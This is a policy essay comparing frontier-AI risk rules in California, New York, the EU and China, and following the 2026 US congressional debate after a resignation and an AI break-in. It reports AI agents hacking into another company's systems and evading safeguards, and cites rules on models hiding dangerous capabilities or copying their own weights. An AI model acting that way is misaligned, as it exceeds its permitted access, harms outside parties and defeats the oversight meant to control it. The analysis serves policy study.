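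New York kept stricter duties than California. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White point to its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and conclude that it sets another separate state standard. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the enforcement office's running costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The matching definitions show that a joint list of risks can spread between states, but New York copied California, so they are not evidence that the two legislatures reached the same view independently.

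### Four risks that companies must assess in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies signing the code must always assess four risks.

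The first risk in the code is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

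Two of these definitions are broader than California's. The weapons clause explicitly includes accidents, and the cyberattack clause does not exclude attacks that people supervise, so it would cover the gang that robs banks. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, apart from a rule on theft by false pretences that applies only when a model acts without oversight.

A company follows the same steps for each risk. It identifies how the harm could come about, analyses how likely and severe it is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company takes further precautions and assesses the risk again. The company must do this at least once before it puts a model on the EU market, and it reports what it has done to the Commission's AI Office. As in California, the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

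Some details of the code come very close to the common-cause argument that misuse and loss of control should share safeguards, because they treat a human attacker and a misaligned model as versions of the same security problem. When a company tests a model for dangerous skills, it has to try at least as hard as a malicious user would to draw them out, and it has to guard against the model deliberately hiding them. The code's definition of an "insider threat" covers both a disgruntled employee and a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

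The code covers present harms in a second, longer list, which companies must draw on when they look for further risks. This list includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security and sexual images made without consent. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Discrimination by a simple hiring program would not meet the first condition. The EU handles such harms through other parts of the AI Act, which regulate high-risk uses of AI.

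People who agree on the risks can still disagree about who should have to deal with them. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties that apply to such models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to models at the frontier.

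### China's longer list

In September 2025, a technical standards body and a computer emergency response body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The framework is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly 30 risks in it.

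The Chinese framework has much more on extreme risks than the version of a year earlier. It includes the danger that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Unusually, it describes this as a "loss of control" over knowledge, meaning that those who guard the knowledge lose control of it. In the European code, the term refers to losing control of the model itself. The Chinese framework also covers that risk. An appendix calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages, and the suggested safeguards include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

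The framework also covers harms that the American definitions leave out. It predicts a significant decline in demand for traditional labour and raises the concern that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to learn and create independently. Other entries deal with emotional dependence on human-like chatbots and with criminals who train "malicious models" from open-source ones. Politically sensitive content remains a major concern throughout. Sheehan and Singer point out that controlling such content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect this to continue.

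The Chinese framework generally pairs each risk with its own technical countermeasure. Developers should keep sensitive material out of the training data to address weapons risks, and build in ways to stop the system to address loss of human control. Neither remedy replaces the other, since a model trained without material on viruses could still resist shutdown, and an emergency switch does little once a terrorist has a model running on his own computer. For open-source models, the countermeasure is little more than a recommendation to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

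The framework does have some tools that apply across its list. It calls for a national system of safety assessment, and it grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Ten days after the release, the standards body invited organisations to help turn this grading into a formal standard.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, though it can also be read mainly as diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that one of the framework's aims is to advance international cooperation on AI safety, and an expert quoted in China Daily presented it as a further step toward international norms. The entries on weapons and loss of control might therefore be there for foreign readers. However, China released the framework at a national cybersecurity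 event instead of at the United Nations a week later, and the first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Some of those standards are already in force, but the binding ones so far cover the labelling of AI-generated content, not catastrophic risks.

### Where the four texts agree

The table compares the main points of the four texts. The Chinese column lists only some of that framework's many risks.

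| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction | As in California | Help with attacks, and accidents | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge |
| Cyberattack | Only without meaningful human oversight | As in California | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Criminals who train malicious models |
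| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | As in California | People cannot reliably direct, modify or stop a model | People lose the final say over a system |
| Manipulation | Only as fraud by an unsupervised model | As in California | Named risk | Political content and emotional dependence |
| Present harms | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | On a second list that companies must consider | Job loss and weaker learning, among others |
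| Main instruments | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure filings | Repeated assessment and mitigation, reports to the AI Office | A countermeasure for each risk, grading, technical standards |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Guidance |

All four texts include both weapons and loss of control. Because the texts come from very different political systems, this overlap is better evidence for the first sign than a summit communiqué would be. Officials had to turn each danger into something a company could assess or prevent, and they put loss of control, once a specialist worry, next to weapons, a risk that armies have handled for decades.

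Governments agree less further down the table. In the European code, manipulation is a threat to democracy and fundamental rights, while the Chinese authorities worry about content that threatens their own political control. A chatbot that helped people organise a protest might be seen as a danger in China and a normal use of free speech in Europe. The American definitions and the Chinese framework are almost opposites on present harms.

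The second sign is clearest in California, New York and the EU. In all three, a developer writes a plan, uses it to assess its models and reports to a public body. A company that sells the same model in California and Europe could probably use many of the same tests for weapons risks in both places. The main difference is what the company must do after a bad result. The European code requires it to keep reducing an unacceptable risk, while California mostly requires it to do whatever its own framework promised. China's framework lists the risks together but doesn't give them a single remedy, although its grading standard could change this.

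### Which offices handle the risks

For the third sign, the four texts give responsibility to different bodies. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, New York set up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, and the EU has its AI Office. China's framework comes from organisations under its internet regulator. Some governments also have institutes that test models, including the renamed British and American ones. According to RUSI's commentary on the Paris summit, China has established an AI Safety Association with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

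Each of these bodies handles misuse and loss of control together, which is a form of consolidation. But they may treat the same report differently. Emergency planners might ask how many people could die, while a financial department may be more used to checking whether a company has filed its papers correctly. It is too early to judge their work by results, since California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028.

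The European case also shows that a regulator can be given rules to enforce before it has enough specialists to enforce them. The experts who chaired the code's drafting recommended increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. As a model for recruitment, they cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which has many specialists but no regulation to enforce.

### Summits after Bletchley

Diplomats have found it harder than legislators to maintain a shared list of risks and remedies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, participants continued the work begun by the Bletchley Declaration. According to RUSI, they received an interim version of the international safety report, and a wider group of companies presented safety frameworks. The focus was still on the most advanced models.

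France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and shifted the focus to innovation and economic opportunity. In his RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier traced the term "frontier AI", describes how President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. Discussion of the newly finished safety report was confined to a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

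A draft of the summit's statement leaked on the first morning. Ó hÉigeartaigh found it vague, with no firm commitments and only a passing allusion to the aims of Bletchley. He also cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign, and observers suspected that it objected to language on diversity and inclusion. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on harder questions of national security. By the end of the summit, several other countries from the Bletchley process had also declined to sign.

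The two best-known refusals therefore had different causes. Britain wanted more in the statement about security, while the United States apparently wanted less about social questions. A version that satisfied Britain might have been easier for the Americans to sign, but it would have moved further from the themes France had chosen.

The Paris summit is also relevant to the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. If it does, delegates should have discussed those harms more once catastrophe was off the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too. Delegates focused on investment and competition instead. One summit can't settle the question, and he cared mainly about frontier risks, but his account suggests that attention to both kinds of risk can fall at the same time.

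The next summit was to be in New Delhi. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against using it to combine extreme risks, faster development, diversity and social harms in one agenda. He expected this to cause confusion, increase tension between the groups that cared about each issue, and produce weak agreements on all of them. He preferred separate talks on safety and security, partly because the United States would be more likely to join. His advice would keep misuse and loss of control together but separate both from present harms, much as California's definition does.

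### Three meanings of "safety"

Governments that use the same words may mean different things by them. Guo and Zhang (2026) tested this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* with official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. The texts included the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Guo and Zhang built a network of terms for each jurisdiction. A computer program moved through the texts in windows of 15 words and recorded which terms appeared together. To avoid linking words merely because both were common, they scored each pair by comparing how often the two terms shared a window with how often they would by chance. A score of 0 means the terms appear together no more often than chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang then counted each term's connections and measured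 how well connected it was to other well-connected terms.

In the EU texts, "high risk" had the most connections, and the terms best connected to other important terms were about certification, such as "conformity assessment". The American texts centred on "risk", with strong links among areas of use such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, the central term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the strongest cluster was about generated content and its labelling.

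The word closest to "safety" also differed. It was "health" in the EU (with a score of 0.52), "robustness" in the United States (0.38) and "stability" in China (0.24). Guo and Zhang infer that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that shared words hide differences in what is being regulated, and argue that technical adjustments alone cannot align the three.

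Some of these conclusions rest on thin evidence. A word that appears once falls into 15 successive windows, and in Guo and Zhang's figures for the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" appear in 15 windows each. The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering quality therefore seems to rest on a single mention of each word. The European link between safety and health has much stronger support, with 715 shared windows. The contrast between European rights and American markets is also less clear than Guo and Zhang suggest, because "right" had more connections in the American network (0.37) than in the European one (0.31).

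Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do and that their study is a snapshot. It also covers AI policy as a whole, in which rules for frontier models are a small part. This helps reconcile their results with the agreement in the table. Governments can disagree widely about the purpose of AI regulation and still want to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The study is stronger evidence against a common policy on all AI risks than against a common short list of extreme risks.

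### Competing to define the danger

In the China Daily article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing offers a political explanation for these differences. Governments usually identify a danger before looking for a remedy. With nuclear weapons, they could measure the blast and the radiation. But nobody can yet prove whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so each government can promote the definition that suits it. The professor argues that governments therefore design the remedy first and then define the problem to fit it.

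On this account, Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models because it makes their companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI because they can build on their experience with data protection. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The author argues that companies and academics likewise stress the risks they are best placed to study.

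This resembles Kingdon's point that specialists often have a solution before they have a problem. It also explains why governments might sign a joint declaration and go on competing. But the description of the United States fits the companies better than the government, whose representatives reportedly wanted existential risk kept out of the Paris statement. China's own framework is also hard to reconcile with the argument. If existential risk were mainly an American story that favoured American companies, Chinese officials would have had good reason to leave out loss of control, but they gave it more prominence.

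The author accepts that the dangers are real and still considers technical research and safeguards essential, but rejects a single global framework as neither achievable nor necessary. The author argues that governments should instead try different rules and learn from one another. New York's borrowing from California is a small example, although the two states already shared a language, a legal tradition and many of the same companies. China and the West might more realistically start with a shared test for one danger, such as AI help with biological weapons. Each government could use the test under its own law and for its own reasons.

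## Whether alarm turns into law

Binding rules are the fourth sign of consolidation. California, New York and the European Union have already adopted binding rules for the most capable AI models, but the US Congress has not. Between July and December 2026, the United States had a serious incident, a national election, warnings from inside the industry, and company heads who said they wanted regulation. Conditions for a new law are rarely this good, so the period is the clearest test so far of whether alarm about AI leads to legislation.

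### From the break-in to the White House

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Within days more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had signed a petition to the US government, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The petition asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists that deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. This may be the same petition with more signatures.

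Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had a much bigger effect on Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and the essay soon prompted an antitrust lawsuit.

President Trump rejected the warnings. When a reporter asked on 10 September whether he worried about human extinction, he said he did not, and that he worried about what would happen if America failed to "win AI". Four days later he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* recounts. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

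Hopes for a Senate bill soon faded. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. By 16 September, the window for action before the November election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring AI "kill switches" by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected.

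*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. The same day, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By 1 October a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

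Democrats won both houses of Congress in November but do not take control until January. As of 4 December, members had no clear consensus on which ideas should become law or whether federal rules should override state ones, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends will have to start again.

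### What each bill treats as the problem

The bills address different problems, so they would require companies to do different things. The table combines WLRN's account, a mid-November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), and later news reports.

| Proposal | Problem | Main tools | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
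| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Independent audits, incident reports, emergency orders to suspend a model | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Systems that people cannot stop | Duty to maintain a means of shutdown, government shutdown orders | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Systems that people cannot stop | Kill switch that the company controls | Paul blocked quick passage |
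| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Catastrophic risk | Reportedly, legal responsibility for reducing a model's harms | Talks stalled before the election |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Systems that match or surpass people | Permanent ban, and a pause until a new agency exists | Still a proposal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Agents that act unnoticed | Federal standards for organisations that use agents | Still a proposal |
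| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Hacking by agents | Right to sue operators and developers | Still a proposal |

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how these tools differ. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor might have found in advance that OpenAI's test environment was insecure. A kill switch would have helped only after OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing. Standards for how organisations track and monitor agents might have led it to notice sooner. A right to sue would have helped Hugging Face afterwards, and the threat of a lawsuit might have made OpenAI more careful.

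Most of these tools would do less to stop a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus. A kill switch is useless if nobody notices the request, and a terrorist would ignore guidance on the responsible use of agents. An audit could cover both his request and an agent's escape, so the FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing misuse and loss of control together. Warner's July policy framework also does this in part, by proposing federal testing of models and a ban on software meant to bypass their safety controls. Several of the other bills respond mainly to the summer's news about rogue agents.

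The scope of the superintelligence ban depends heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. A summary of the bill described it as systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so the ban could apply to existing models if they had to meet only one or two of the criteria. It would be much narrower if a model had to meet all of them.

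Even for a simple idea such as a kill switch, lawmakers have to decide which systems need one. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Kennedy had described his bill as covering "advanced" models, so a precise threshold might have answered Paul's objection, but it would not have settled their disagreement over how much Congress needs to know before it acts.

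The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The companies' duties would depend on their revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. In November Lori Trahan was adding to the bill audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

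### Why a resignation drew more attention than a break-in

The resignation of one employee, Coxon, alarmed Congress more than a real attack on a company did, which seems odd. The reaction was also broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and it brought in lawmakers who rarely argue about AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

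One reason is probably that Coxon's message needed no explanation. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. To understand the break-in, a member of Congress had to know what an agent is, how companies test models and what Hugging Face does. The break-in also had no visible human victims.

After four months at Anthropic, Coxon had also given up his equity in the company to speak out, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, still called it a coordinated media operation to scare the public. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was staying there, publicly agreed with Coxon, and so did his colleague Samuel Marks.

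The two stories also differed in whom they blamed. OpenAI presented the break-in as a mistake during testing, while Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead despite their own fears. People are more likely to see a political problem when they can name someone responsible, as with Hajer's dead trees. Coxon spoke up two months before an election, when members of Congress had more reason to respond in public.

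All of this is inference, since nobody has tested which feature of the story mattered. The July break-in also made Coxon's resignation harder to ignore, and the same post might have drawn far less notice in June. The resignation, in turn, renewed lawmakers' attention to the break-in. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI asking for details of the incident, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter about reports of wider attempts by its agents to evade safeguards.

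Coxon's resignation had less effect on what the bills contained. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, so soon after OpenAI's disclosure that they had probably drafted much of both bills beforehand. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, and the Senate draft revised a bill from 2023. In Kingdon's terms, several solutions were ready before the problem became urgent. Some of Coxon's listeners were also unconvinced, including a senior House Democrat who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

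### One clause and no penalty

The one-page White House Accord sets out four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord's monitoring clause combines different risks. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Biological and chemical threats are mostly about misuse, while unintended hacking is an accident or a loss of control. As with the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories did not have to say which danger was worse. But the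 wording on unintended hacking is far more concrete than the Declaration's "issues of control", and it fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly.

The document is much vaguer about what happens when a company fails, and it sets no penalty. It also sets no common test and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could choose a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

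The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both views fit the text, which says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. According to Business Standard, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so for now they will write the rules themselves.

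So nobody can enforce the American text that most neatly joins misuse and loss of control. The White House has been more open to laws on other subjects. The legislative framework it published in March asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. The government is proposing laws on the more familiar concerns, which is the reverse of what critics of the extinction storyline would expect.

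### Which stream was missing

Kingdon's three streams help explain why so much alarm produced no federal law. The problem stream was strong, because OpenAI's disclosure was a focusing event and Coxon and the heads of several companies then told Congress that the danger was serious. Sanger and Volz write that until Coxon's resignation, many lawmakers had noticed AI only because voters disliked data centres.

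The policy stream was full of ideas, but specialists and lawmakers had not narrowed them down. A senator who wanted to act could choose among licensed auditors, shutdown duties, standards, lawsuits and a ban, and supporters of one did not necessarily accept another. All of these options also raised the question of state laws. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined consumer, child safety and existential risk groups in a letter to the Senate. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. Shared demands like these could narrow the choice, but the groups sent the letter only days before the House went into recess.

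The political stream was missing, because Trump opposed regulation and the Republicans who led both houses showed little urgency. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive as long as Trump opposed regulation. Michael Garcia, a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that staff were afraid of "getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible policies, and that the administration had then changed or dropped them.

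Congress could find time for an AI issue when its leaders wanted it to. Protests against data centres took place across the country in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who should pay for the energy infrastructure that data centres need. In the Senate it won 57 votes, three short of the 60 usually needed to advance a bill. The issue was prominent enough to get the bill a vote, but the parties still disagreed over whether it should be binding. Democrats blocked it because it would only have required state regulators to consider making companies pay, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

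The November election changed only part of the political stream. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60. To override a Trump veto, they will need two-thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes in favour. Cruz hopes that both parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

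Treating AI risks as one problem also creates a dispute over who is in charge. AI affects jobs, the armed forces and much else, so no existing committee covers all of it. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the discussion together, but Cruz said taking the issue away from his committee and others made no sense. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a similar panel there. Officials may accept that several risks form one problem and still resist giving it to a single body, because they would lose influence over their part of it.

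### How a new issue becomes partisan

Lawmakers from both parties sponsored several of the 2026 bills. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that such cooperation will last. It draws on a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of four debates over state AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022.

The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 of them (about 2%), from 44 states, took part. About 73% of respondents thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties differed more on how to respond, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans favoured softer oversight or self-regulation. Because so few legislators replied and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, the exact figures matter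 less than the general pattern.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict, the first of which is how people define the problem. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, then argued for transparency instead after opponents disputed this. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

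The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan opposition. In 2019, Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

Who takes part in the debate also matters. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, insurers and business groups opposed civil rights and consumer groups, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it.

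The fourth trigger is the policy field people attach the issue to. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it out of the usual partisan argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice of field "subsystem shopping".

These findings fit much of what happened in 2026. Loss of control was a new danger that neither party was identified with, so a conservative like Kennedy and a socialist like Sanders could both warn about it. They disagreed about the remedy. Kennedy wanted a switch that companies controlled, while Sanders wanted a ban and a new agency. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side sees a first step and the other a way to avoid stricter rules. Amodei's and Sacks's comments on the Accord illustrate this well.

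The theory fits other events less well. Kennedy and Paul belong to the same party, so partisanship cannot explain why one blocked the other. The study also looks only at particular uses of AI in state politics before ChatGPT, and only at laws that passed. It can suggest what might divide Congress, but it can't show that the same triggers stopped the federal bills.

### Whether the methods of 2023 still work

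In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the 2025 Paris summit, Leicht argues that safety advocates succeeded in 2023 because they reached politicians first. Leaders such as Rishi Sunak knew they understood little about AI and wanted experts to explain it. The experts could present its dangers along with the basic facts, and few people were offering a different account.

Leicht thinks this no longer works, because politicians now believe they understand AI and can easily find out which side an expert took on California's SB 1047. So he thinks advocates need ordinary political power, and he sees three possible sources: voters could make the issue a priority, a party could adopt it, or the proposals could be uncontroversial enough to pass quietly with support from both parties. He thinks the safety movement has none of these. He also warns that renaming "safety" as "security"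 would fool nobody unless the policies changed too.

The events of 2026 support his point about experts. Neither the scientists' letter nor Amodei's essay moved the White House toward binding rules, and Sacks treated Coxon's warning as a campaign for regulation. A message that spread among the public did more to stir Congress than the scientists did.

Leicht's other two points now look weaker. He accepted that an accident could change the politics but thought advocates could not count on one. Several accidents have happened since. Senate Democrats now promise to make AI a top priority. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question combined the two issues.

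Advocates have also built the broad alliances that Leicht thought risky. He feared that joining opponents of data centres or defenders of jobs would tie the movement to unpopular causes. In September the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the president of America's largest union federation among the scheduled speakers. This is a discourse coalition in Hajer's sense, since the speakers share a story about uncontrolled AI and little else. The coalition's ability to agree on a bill will be a better test of Leicht's warning than its size.

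### Voluntary steps or a ban

Defenders of voluntary measures argue that Congress does not yet know what to require. Paul wanted to understand the technology before imposing broad duties, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that legislation could not be rushed. A company can replace a weak safety test in weeks, while a test written into law might stay for years. If the danger turns out to be small, a strict law will have needlessly slowed useful work. Trump adds that China would take the lead, an argument that applies to any rule that slows American companies.

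Uncertainty is a better argument against fixed technical standards than against binding rules in general. A duty to report incidents would help reduce the uncertainty, whichever side turned out to be right. As ARI and its allies object, voluntary measures go only as far as companies let them. Early in the summer Trump created a voluntary 30-day safety review for new frontier models, but Sanger and Volz found it full of loopholes, including an exemption for open-source models. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, an internal team that can only advise would not have been enough.

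More than 70 British MPs and peers have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement to prevent it. They are a small minority of Parliament, whose elected house alone has 650 members. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post argues that their call matters even if no ban follows, because AI safety is moving from technology policy into national security, where governments accept economic costs more readily.

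That may prove true in Britain, but in the United States, Trump has used national security mainly as a reason to go faster. A ban in one country would also leave companies elsewhere free to continue, so the British parliamentarians want an international agreement, and Sanders has called for a treaty between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.
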